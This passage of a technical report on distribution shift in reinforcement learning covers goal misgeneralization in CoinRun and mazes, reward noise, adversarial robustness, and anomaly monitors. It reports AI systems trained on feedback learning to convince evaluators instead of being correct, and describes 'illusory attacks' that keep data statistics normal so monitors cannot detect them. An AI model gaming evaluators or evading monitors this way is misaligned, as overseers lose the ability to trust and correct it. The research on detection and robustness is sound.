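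A treatment is admissible in a given state only if doctors had used it more than 20 times in that state. To test robustness, the researchers made each admissible action inadmissible with probability σ, leaving at least one in every state. If a policy chose a blocked action, the simulator picked one of the remaining actions at random. They ran this test 32 times for each policy, then repeated it in a variant that admits any treatment used more than five times.

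Survival varied more between repetitions in the variant, where the best policy's normal return was 0.96. Choudhary and colleagues believe that this unrealistically high figure comes from rare treatments that happened to precede good outcomes. A policy that depends on a few such treatments does well only while they remain available.

The experiment is a mild test of blocked actions. At σ = 1 each state has only one action left, chosen at random, and every policy gives the same treatment. The return should then be close to that of random treatment, so the best policy can lose only about 0.10 in the main simulation and 0.22 in the variant. Every substitute is also a treatment that doctors used in that state.

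With the occasional substitutions of Tessler and colleagues, the robot may get its chosen action the next time it reaches the same state, but a blocked action fails every time. If the environment ignores the command, the agent can get stuck permanently. For example, if an agent without memory or randomness presses a broken lift button, it sees the same closed doors and keeps pressing the button until the episode ends.

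### New actions and new meanings

A frozen policy can't use an action added after training. A network with 25 outputs, one for each treatment, has no output for a 26th. An engineer could attach one, but its connections would be untrained, so the policy would choose the new treatment arbitrarily. Widening the limits on a continuous action doesn't help much either, because the network has learned to give commands only within the old limits. An exception is a policy that receives a description of its available actions as input, as language-model agents do with software tools.

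Adding a new action does not reduce a frozen policy's return. If a new drug could raise survival from 0.88 to 0.93, the frozen policy would still achieve 0.88. The logs would not show the five-point shortfall, which would appear only in a comparison with a retrained policy.

Giving an old action a new meaning can be much worse than removing it. If the motors in the tilt loop fail completely, a one-degree lean grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and passes 12 degrees after 14 steps. If a technician wires them backwards, each correction pushes the robot further in the direction it is leaning. The lean then grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 per step and passes 12 degrees after four steps. Similarly, if someone reverses the order of the dose levels in a treatment program, the patients who need the largest dose get the smallest, whereas random doses would sometimes be right.

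A remapped action is worse than a missing one if its new effect has a lower value than whatever the environment does when the action is missing. A brake pedal that now brakes gently is better than no brake, and a button that sends the lift to the wrong floor may still get the agent out of a loop. But if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot arm holding still above a table, a missing action is usually less harmful than a wrong one.

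A monitor that compares each command with its effect can easily detect both kinds of change once the policy uses the affected action. Changes to rarely used actions are harder to detect. If a fault disconnects an emergency brake, the vehicle can make thousands of normal trips before it needs to stop and the fault becomes apparent. A technician can find the fault earlier by testing the brake.

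## Changes in the reward and in the cues that pointed to it

A robot with accurate sensors, working motors and familiar ground can still stop being useful because its owner now wants something else. The phrase "reward change" can also refer to two other problems. In the first, an agent that is still learning receives wrong rewards and may learn the wrong behaviour from them. In the second, the reward stays the same but the goal moves away from a landmark that always marked it in training, so an agent that learned to head for the landmark misses the goal.

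### A frozen policy whose owner has new wishes

Suppose the robot carries a parcel across the yard. A delivery is worth 200 points and every second costs one point. Trotting takes 20 seconds and makes 100 loud steps, while creeping takes 80 seconds and makes 10. Training produces a robot that trots. Then a baby arrives, and the owner deducts a point for every loud step:

| | Trotting | Creeping |
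|---|---|---|
| Old wishes | 180 | 120 |
| New wishes | 80 | 110 |

The frozen robot keeps trotting, and its return drops by 100 points. Retraining would recover only 30 of them, because even the quieter gait earns at most 110.

The drop in return can mislead in other ways too. If the owner halves every value, the return halves, but trotting is still the better gait and nothing needs fixing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) mentions such rescaling as a change that preserves the ranking of policies. If the owner instead starts to value something the robot never does, such as closing the gate behind it, the return doesn't drop, although a retrained robot would get a higher one.

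The sensor data don't show the change, just as they didn't when the owner no longer needed the ledge crossing. Because the robot moves exactly as before, an engineer can calculate the harm by counting the seconds and loud steps in old recordings and scoring them under the new reward. Old recordings aren't enough after a change in dynamics, because the robot then visits different states. But even when only the reward changes, the engineer has to know that the owner's wishes have changed, and someone has to express the new wishes as numbers.

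Schott and colleagues don't count reward changes as a robustness problem. They ask how a policy can keep earning the training reward when something disturbs its observations or its dynamics, and by that standard they are right. A change in what the owner wants doesn't distort the policy's observations or push it into unfamiliar states, so training it to withstand disturbances wouldn't have helped. But the trotting robot is still worth 100 points less to its owner. More robustness could make things worse, because the robot would keep trotting past the nursery even when its observations or dynamics were disturbed.

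Some policies take a description of the task, such as a written instruction, as an input. If their owner changes the instruction, the policy receives the new purpose as an observation. Whether the policy follows it depends on whether training covered instructions of that kind.

### Learning from wrong rewards

If the robot is still learning, a faulty reward can change its behaviour. Suppose it can take a path, where 80% of its deliveries succeed, or cross the lawn, where 70% do. A camera checks each delivery and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the camera misjudges a random 20% of deliveries, the recorded success rates are 68% and 62%. The path still has the higher rate, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, and the robot needs about 3.4 times as many attempts to tell the routes apart as reliably. If the camera misjudged a random 50%, both routes would show a 50% success rate and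 the robot could not learn from the rewards which one is better.

A much smaller error can mislead the robot if it favours one route. Suppose the camera records every delivery on the path correctly but records half of the failed deliveries on the lawn as successes. Only 15% of lawn deliveries are wrongly recorded, but this raises the lawn's recorded success rate from 70% to 85%, above the path's 80%, so the robot switches to the lawn. Its recorded success rate then rises from 80% to 85% while its real one falls from 80% to 70%, so anyone who watches the rewards will think the robot has improved.

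The effect also appears when people give the rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, correct such errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true reward is recorded as each possible value. From an estimate of this table they compute substitute rewards that equal the true reward on average. If the camera misses a share m of the deliveries and reports a share f of the failures as deliveries, the substitutes are

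$$\hat r(\text{success})=\frac{1-f}{1-m-f},\qquad \hat r(\text{failure})=\frac{-f}{1-m-f}$$

On the lawn, m is 0 and f is 0.5, so a recorded success counts as 1 and a recorded failure as −1. The average is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, which is the true value. A single table for the whole yard wouldn't help, because it would correct both routes in the same way and leave the lawn ahead. In their experiments, agents trained on the substitute rewards earned more and learned faster than agents trained by existing methods. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) addresses errors that change which policy is best, like those of the camera on the lawn. Its method learns the whole distribution of the recorded rewards by treating this as a classification problem.

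A constant error can also matter. Adding the same amount to every step's reward is harmless if all episodes are equally long. But if a fault adds two points per second to the parcel robot's reward, the robot gains a point each second instead of losing one, and it can learn to take longer than necessary.

Schott and colleagues list random noise in training rewards among the ways to make a policy more robust, though they consider such methods suitable for mild uncertainty and not for abrupt changes in dynamics. Delay experiments by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues showed that learners also cope well with late rewards. A learner's tolerance for reward errors therefore depends less on their size than on whether they make one behaviour look better than another.

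Retraining an agent with correct rewards for a new goal doesn't erase the old one either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in small mazes, then trained copies of them to reach a different object for another 3 million steps. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents still favoured features of their first goal, even features that the second stage had never rewarded. If the two goals shared a feature, for example if both were red, the agents came to value red more and learned much less about the new shape. A robot retrained for a new purpose may therefore serve that purpose where it was retrained but partly return to the old one elsewhere.

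### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and ran the agent without further training. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

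They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, and the physics and controls stayed the same. In this report's terms, only the starting situation changed. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the first.

The researchers also tested what the agent had learned to pursue by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right. "Go right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

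How much the agent loses depends on where the coin lies. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent's small lead comes from avoiding monsters and pits, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

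Armstrong and colleagues raised the figure to 71.70% with a proprietary method. The method used images of the new levels to produce two guesses at the true goal, and a person picked the right one. The agent then trained further on the new levels with the chosen guess as its reward, so this result doesn't show how a frozen policy would perform.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal could do much more damage than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent does harm only by accident. CoinRun can't test this, since missing a coin is a mild harm and the worst result in the game is a score of zero.

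### How often training has to separate the goal from the cue

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it wherever it was placed. Mazes needed more variety: when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, it kept relying on the corner until they varied the cheese's position over a fairly large region.

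*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of its average return. Real training never finds the exact best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may produce this mouse. The same mouse nearly always fails when the cheese is away from the corner in every maze. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers the case with no exceptions. It proves that if the training environment fits two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

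In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training on randomly varied mazes failed in this way until about 10% of the mazes separated the goal from the cue. In one of their three environments, where a dish marked the cheese during training, 1% was enough. The 2% that helped in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

They also tested training methods that look for mazes with high *regret*, which is the best return possible in a maze minus the return the agent gets there. A mouse that always heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so these methods train it more and more on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was in the corner in 99% of the original mazes, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find the cheese. The strongest method worked at every nonzero share of exceptional mazes they tried, down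 to one in 100,000, but it used a program that calculated the best possible return for each maze. Without that program, the method had to rely on the best return seen so far. In a game with keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training because high returns were rare in the levels that mattered. The approach also works only if the designer can build the exceptional mazes and reward the agent correctly in them.

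### Which cue the agent picks up

If several goals fit the training, it is hard to predict which one the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer simple or frequent cues. In their game of keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

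They trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding the cases where the red line stood in the way, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so the type of network alone doesn't determine which cue an agent will follow.

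Each agent's choices are fairly consistent, though. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of held-out pairs. An engineer could therefore learn a good deal about an agent's hidden preferences by testing it on pairs of objects before deployment.

Language models can show the same separation between skill and goal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model deliberately built to fail. The researchers first taught it to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers,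 and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were identical. Training favoured Alice because she got more reward on A, and this also made the model refuse questions labelled B.

In a version with years as labels, a model trained on 2025 questions did poorly on questions from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not improve its answers to 2027 questions. Someone who retrained such a model every year would always be a year behind. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like their constructed ones, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

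A less artificial case comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). A language-model agent solved every grid puzzle in which it needed a key to open a door, but objects such as keys also influenced its movements when they were useless. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

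### Atari games made easier

Removing a cue that an agent relies on can lower its performance even when the task becomes easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this with HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari video games. They gave trained agents simplified versions of the games the agents had learned. They report that the agents' scores dropped heavily while human players' scores did not, and they attribute the drop to shortcuts the agents learned in training.

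The drops appeared with several training algorithms and network designs. Earlier robustness tests couldn't show this difference between agents and people because they mostly made tasks harder, which lowers people's scores too. An engineer therefore can't assume that a frozen agent will cope with a change just because the change makes the task easier.

A low score on a simplified game also doesn't show that the agent has the wrong goal. In a game about crossing a busy road, for example, an agent that learned to time its steps by the passing cars might stand at the kerb when the cars stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish such shortcuts in behaviour from shortcuts in the goal, where the agent still acts capably. Shortcuts in the goal are harder to notice during monitoring, because an agent like the one in CoinRun doesn't look broken the way an agent stuck at the kerb does.

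### Why competent pursuit of the wrong goal looks normal

When the coin in a CoinRun level is moved, the agent still runs right, jumps over pits and avoids monsters as it did in training. Each action has its usual effect, so a monitor of transitions trained on the original levels gets no evidence of a change. Only the coin's position in the image is different. A monitor that tracked the coin would detect the change as soon as the coin appeared, since no training level had a coin in the middle. But a general-purpose monitor has no information that the coin matters more than the colour of the ground, and the coin takes up very few pixels.

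*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a CoinRun agent can detect this situation and ask for help. When the agent asked, a second agent, trained on moved coins, chose its next action. In the first test, the agent asked whenever it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin, and asked mostly at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin. That makes sense because training levels had always ended there with a reward, so standing at the wall without one was new.

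Next they used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal data look like, on the images or on the agent's internal features. The features worked better than the images, but only about as well as asking for help at random moments. Asking based on the agent's own uncertainty did clearly worse. Random requests at least bring in the helper early, before the agent has run past the coin.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a better alarm was possible by training two more on the levels with moved coins, which a real operator wouldn't have in advance. Both did far better than the earlier methods. The image-based alarm triggered a request for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The alarm based on the agent's internal features triggered requests less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. The researchers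 suspect that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no alarm built on those features can react to it.

Checking whether the agent acts purposefully doesn't help either. Langosco and colleagues constructed paths in a grid and used a formal test to compare how well each path fit the pursuit of some goal with how well it fit a fixed set of reactions. The test gave a 0.9999 probability of purposeful behavior both for paths to the correct goal and for paths to the goal's old location. It gave 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. An alarm based on this test would therefore miss an agent heading for the wrong place, although it would catch a confused one.

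During training, a second network called the critic learns to predict the agent's future reward. In CoinRun, it predicted the most reward near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. A monitor that relied on the critic would therefore predict a good result just as the agent reached the wall without the coin.

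## Comparing the kinds of change under equal disturbance

Most of the losses described so far come from different robots, tasks and sizes of disturbance, so they don't show which kind of change is worst. A few studies apply several kinds of change to the same agent. Their rankings disagree, mostly because it is unclear when an error in a sensor reading is as large as an error in torque.

### Three kinds of noise on a simulated runner

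Gu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm) to train HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged simulated runner with six motors. They trained it without noise, froze the policy, and then added random noise either to its observations or to its commands. In a separate experiment they added noise to the rewards during training and tested the resulting policies without noise. With no noise anywhere, the return was 5,751. Wibowo and colleagues list the other returns:

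| Where the noise was | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, in testing | 901 (−84%) | 616 (−89%) |
| Commands, in testing | 3,790 (−34%) | 3,072 (−47%) |
| Rewards, in training | 6,812 (+18%) | 6,351 (+10%) |

The last row compares policies from different training runs, so it doesn't measure harm to a frozen policy. Random errors that average zero don't change which behaviour earns the most, which may explain why the runner still learned to run, but not why it ran better. Gu and colleagues suggest that disturbances in training may improve performance in undisturbed tests. The improvement may also be partly due to chance, since training runs of the same algorithm often end at quite different returns.

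At 0.10, observation noise had already done most of the damage it could do, so the other two rows may overstate how much worse it is than command noise. When the noise rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the runner lost only another 285 points with noisy observations, compared with 718 with noisy commands.

### Why equal standard deviations are not equal disturbances

Wibowo and colleagues warn that changes with equal standard deviations need not be equally strong. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle is about six degrees. An error of 0.1 radians per second is minor for a joint that swings at several radians per second. Commands range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.1 in a command is a twentieth of the full range.

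The effect of sensor noise also depends on the number of readings. The runner's policy takes in 17, all of them noisy. If a one-unit change in any reading changes each torque by one unit, independent errors of 0.1 combine to 0.1 × √17, or about 0.41, in every torque. That is about four times the noise in the command test. In the small tilt loop, the policy multiplies a single reading by 0.7. Noise of one degree there makes the robot sway by 0.81 degrees if it enters through the sensor and by 1.15 degrees if it enters through the motors. Whether sensor noise or motor noise is worse depends on how strongly the policy reacts to its readings.

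Noise in the commands can also shrink before it reaches the robot's body. The simulator used by You and colleagues accepts only commands between −1 and 1, so they had to clip noisy commands to that range. If a policy already commands full torque, clipping removes any noise that would have pushed the torque higher. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, the study of noise during training mentioned earlier, adds that the physics absorbs action noise before it reaches the next state. For this reason, it leaves open why observation noise did more harm in its experiments.

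Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, used a better scale, setting the size of each disturbance as a percentage, in most cases of the reading or command itself or of its possible range. They tested frozen policies from five algorithms on five simulated robots. Up to about 50%, disturbed observations did at least as much harm as disturbed commands, and on HalfCheetah the steepest losses came within the first 10%. After that, the harm from observations levelled off, while the harm from commands kept growing and overtook it. This is plausible, because disturbing a reading that is already useless does little further harm, whereas a disturbance that opposes a command cancels it at 100% and reverses it at 200%.

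So the ranking from Gu and colleagues' runner may hold only for small noise. It also may not hold for every robot, since some command disturbances raised the return of a four-legged ant robot. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the ant's policies were not optimal before the disturbance.

### A short pulse and a repeating wave

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) varied how a disturbance develops over time. Their agents balanced a pole on a cart. The researchers disturbed the observations, the force on the cart, or the dynamics (by tapping the top of the pole). Each kind of disturbance could be random noise, a lasting step change, a pulse of two time steps, or one of two repeating waves.

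They found that agents tolerate disturbed commands best overall, but the ranking of the kinds of disturbance changed with the disturbance's pattern. A pulse in the observations hardly affected any agent, even when it was very large, while a pulse in the force on the cart or the pole could topple the pole. With a repeating wave in the observations, all agents quickly dropped to a score of zero. The observation pulse probably did little harm because, as in the tilt loop, feedback soon corrects a short error, and the motors' limits cap the wrong pushes it causes. A slow wave acts like a bias while it stays on one side of zero.

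Comparing the kinds of change raises the same problem with units as before, because the observation errors are in metres and radians and the forces are in newtons. Glossop and colleagues also chose each range to run from harmless levels to levels at which every agent failed, so how gently a curve falls depends partly on the range they picked. Their score also divides the return by the number of steps the episode lasted, so an agent that drops the pole after 50 of 250 steps is not penalised for the 200 it missed.

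### Five changes in one grid world

Wibowo and colleagues built an experiment to cover all five factors of their formula in a single environment. An agent crosses a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles to reach a target, and it sees only the cells around it. After 250 training episodes, one thing changes:

- the agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions
- the obstacles, which used to stand still, move one cell per step
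- the agent starts on the right side instead of at the bottom
- a move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001, hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, and the target is worth 1 instead of 10
- the software rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action

The agent then keeps learning for 150 more episodes. The researchers ran this with PPO and two other standard algorithms, DQN and A2C. The table gives the average success rate in percent over five runs:

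| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 episodes before the change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.4 |
| After: shifted view | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| After: moving obstacles | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| After: new starting side | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| After: new rewards | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| After: rounded outputs | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

The shifted view was worst for DQN and A2C but nearly harmless for PPO, which was harmed most by moving obstacles. PPO's success rate could rise after a change because it was still improving, but in every case the agents did worse than they would have without the change. If we instead compare success rates at the end of the 150 episodes, the worst change is the new starting side for DQN and the moving obstacles for A2C. Results varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between the algorithms are small compared with this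 variation.

For a frozen policy, the relevant figure is the drop in success rate before any new learning. Wibowo and colleagues report this drop, but they calculate success rate as a running average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most two percentage points. For DQN, the average drop was 2.0 points with the new starting side, which means that all five runs failed in their first episode after the change. With the shifted view it was 1.6 points, so four of the five failed. New rewards and rounded outputs caused no drop. This order is sensible, but it is based on five episodes per change.

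The later decline under the new rewards comes from learning, so it can't happen to a frozen policy. It may not be a failure, because the penalties for a route of more than ten moves now exceed the reward for reaching the target. The success rate is therefore a doubtful measure of harm there.

### Fairer scales

One improvement is to convert observation noise into the command errors it causes. *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) does this for a controller that reduces the drag of a flow. It compares each command with the one the policy would have given with clean readings, and treats the difference as action noise. The noise in the commands, relative to the signal, was of the same order as the noise in the readings. An experimenter could use this conversion to give a robot's sensors and motors noise that affects the torques equally. The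 method doesn't extend to ice or a new starting place, which don't necessarily cause command errors.

Every kind of change can be compared at equal loss. An engineer raises each disturbance until the policy loses, say, a third of its return. For Gu and colleagues' runner, command noise causes that loss at about 0.10. Observation noise would cause it at about 0.04 if the loss grew linearly, and probably earlier, given how steeply the losses reported by Liu and colleagues rose at first. This method shows how much of each disturbance the policy can tolerate, and the engineer can then compare how long a monitor needs to detect each one at those sizes. It can't rank the disturbances by harm, because it sets the harm equal.

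The reverse comparison fixes the divergence, so that an ideal monitor takes equally long to detect every change, and then compares the harm. The faulty motor in the tilt loop made the robot lean by 2.8 degrees and put the monitor's predictions off by 1.4 degrees per step. The sensor's bias would have to be seven degrees to cause prediction errors of the same size, and the robot would then lean by 9.8 degrees, three and a half times as far as with the faulty motor.

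This scale requires an environment with realistic randomness. Most reinforcement learning simulators are deterministic, as noted in the study of plasticity loss. There, even the faintest noise produces states that were impossible before, so the divergence is infinite at every noise level.

Equal real-world frequency is the most useful scale for an operator deciding which sensor or motor to protect first. Maintenance records might show that, in a year, one robot in a hundred has a tilt sensor drift by more than two degrees and one in a hundred has a motor lose more than a tenth of its strength. The operator would then compare the harm from a two-degree drift with the harm from a one-tenth loss of strength, even though the units differ. None of the experiments above takes its sizes from such records, so their results don't show which kind of change will cause the most harm over a year.

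### The worst change of a given size

Two disturbances of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, depending on their direction. Suppose a torque depends equally on 17 readings, and the errors in them have a fixed total size (the square root of the sum of their squares). Errors in a random direction typically change the torque about a quarter (1/√17) as much as errors that all push it the same way. For a policy that works from a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, the ratio is 1/84. Errors can also push the same way at every time step, as when the tilt sensor has a constant bias instead of random noise.

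Tests with random noise can therefore be misleading about the worst case. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, soft actor-critic was among the two most robust algorithms under simple disturbances. But when the researchers computed command disturbances designed to do damage, it lost a large part of its return even to small ones, and the other algorithms were more robust. Gu and colleagues had a language model choose false readings for a simulated ant and compared them with random ones from the same range. The chosen readings did more harm, although they were not guaranteed to be the worst possible.

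A designer can make the worst case the target of training. In a robust Markov decision process, a set 𝒫 of permitted transition rules replaces the single rule p(s′|s,a), and the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the permitted environment that is worst for a given policy, and the outer part picks the policy whose worst case is best. Gu and colleagues cite Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2005) among the theory behind this approach. If the worst rule can be chosen separately for each state and action, the problem has a Bellman equation like the ordinary one:

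$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

That condition makes the mathematics easy but the policy overcautious. It allows a floor to be too slippery for one movement and too sticky for the next, which a real floor can't be.

Crossing the ledge is worth 7.8 points in normal weather and −26.6 in frost. Suppose a detour is worth 5 points in any weather. Ordinary training without frost produces a policy that takes the ledge. If 𝒫 contains both kinds of weather, the robust policy takes the detour, which scores 2.8 points less than the ledge on every normal day and 31.6 more on every frosty one. On average, the detour scores higher only if more than about 8% of days are frosty. The robust policy depends heavily on which environments the designer includes. If the designer adds a flood that makes the detour worse than staying at home, the robust robot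 stays at home.

For false observations, the set 𝒫 gives way to a set B(s) of readings that the sensors might show in state s. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe this version, in which an adversary ν picks the reading:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu(s)\in B(s)}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))$$

If the tilt sensor may be wrong by two degrees, a reading of zero can mean a lean of one degree to the left or to the right. No policy without memory can correct both.

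The starting state can also be disturbed by a limited amount. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) search within a fixed distance of the normal starting state for the one that gives the agents the lowest reward. Their agents cook soup in a video game, and the distance is the number of extra items in the kitchen, such as an onion on an empty counter. This unit is more meaningful than a difference in pixels. Adding a few items reduced the agents' rewards considerably, mostly because the agents lost their skill rather than because they pursued a wrong goal.

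### What adversarial training gains and costs

Nobody can search every permitted environment when the agent is a large neural network, so adversarial training approximates the inner minimum. A second learner searches for disturbances that lower the agent's return, while the agent learns to withstand them. Tessler and colleagues' robots mostly benefited from this training.

Glossop and colleagues found smaller benefits. They tested two adversarial methods, one with a single adversary and one with a group of them, against PPO and soft actor-critic. In their additional tests, the method trained against outside forces did slightly better under strong outside forces, and the method trained against action noise did better under action noise. Under other disturbances they were no better than PPO, and with a repeating wave in the commands they failed more often. Training with an adversary mostly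 protects against the kind of change the adversary can make, so the designer has to guess in advance which kind the agent will face. The single adversary also slowed training.

Adding random noise in training didn't help these agents either. Policies trained without noise almost always did best, even in very noisy tests, and training for up to two million steps didn't change that. When the observations were noisy in training, scores fell to nearly zero. Rodić's driving policies did benefit from training noise, so the result doesn't hold for every task.

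Wang and Liu point out another difficulty with strong adversaries. An agent that fails completely in the altered kitchen earns no rewards to learn from. They therefore first trained it by imitation to act in altered kitchens roughly as it had in the normal one, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal and altered kitchens. The agents became much more robust, and in some cases they also did better in the normal kitchen. Gaining robustness therefore doesn't always lower normal performance, although it has to in the ledge example.

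Some protection against one kind of change extends to others even without an adversary. You and colleagues rewarded robots for predictable movement. These robots had the highest average scores under both action noise and observation noise, and when their bodies were slightly heavier or lighter than in training. The advantage was no longer clear with larger changes in mass.

### Harm in data that look normal

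A robust policy can absorb small disturbances, and a monitor can catch those that make the data look unusual. Franzmeyer and colleagues study disturbances that escape both defenses because they are large but hardly change the statistics of the data. They call such changes illusory attacks when they are deliberate. Their argument rests on a theorem that if the divergence between normal and changed data is zero, no statistical test does better than guessing, however much data it uses.

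An ordinary wiring fault can produce this situation. Suppose a robot faces two doors, each with a light that comes on when that door is unlocked. Each door is unlocked half the time, and the robot earns one point for choosing the unlocked one. If a technician swaps the cables of the two lights, the robot always chooses the locked door, and its return falls from 1 to 0. A log of lights and choices looks the same as before, because each light still comes on half the time and the robot still goes to the lit door.

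In Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step task, the two situations have probabilities of one third and two thirds. The most damaging false observations would change how often each observation appears, which a monitor could notice. Keeping the frequencies normal limits the damage, so the return falls to 1/6 instead of 0. In longer tasks, the false observations also have to follow one another as real ones do, and a more random environment allows more sequences that meet this condition.

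In simulated control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that changes with limited divergence were much harder for automatic detectors to catch than earlier attacks, and a small study with people gave a similar result. An accidental fault is unlikely to imitate normal data so well over a long episode, since its errors would have to be consistent with one another by chance. The theorem therefore matters mainly for deliberate interference and for symmetrical set-ups like the two doors.

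The limit applies only to the data the monitor receives. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the agent gets no trustworthy reward signal after training, and they recommend protecting the hardware and the wider system instead of relying on software alone. At the two doors, a sensor on the handle would reveal the swapped cables at the first attempt.

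## Which changes automatic detectors catch and miss

The ideal test described earlier needs the exact probabilities before and after a change. A real monitor usually has only recordings of normal operation and must estimate from them how unusual each new moment is. Some detectors score single states, others the step from one state to the next, and others short stretches of time. This choice largely determines which changes they can detect.

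### Distance from normal states

The simplest detectors learn which states are normal. Suppose the walking robot's two hip angles each vary with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the legs nearly always swing in opposite directions, so the correlation between the angles is −0.9. A detector can summarize the normal data by the averages μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and how the angles vary together. It then scores a new state x by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

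$$z=(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The score is about 1 when the left leg is 10 degrees forward of its average and the right leg is 10 degrees behind its own. It is 20 when both legs are 10 degrees forward, although each angle on its own is ordinary.

The formula works best if the normal states form a single cloud shaped like a stretched ball. Kernel density estimation doesn't require this. It places a small hill at each recorded state, adds the hills up, and gives a new state a high score if the total there is low. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and then reconstructs it, tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar states, though a very flexible one may reconstruct those well too.

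These detectors all check one moment at a time, so they miss changes that produce ordinary states in the wrong order. For example, a delayed tilt reading looks normal because it was correct a few steps earlier.

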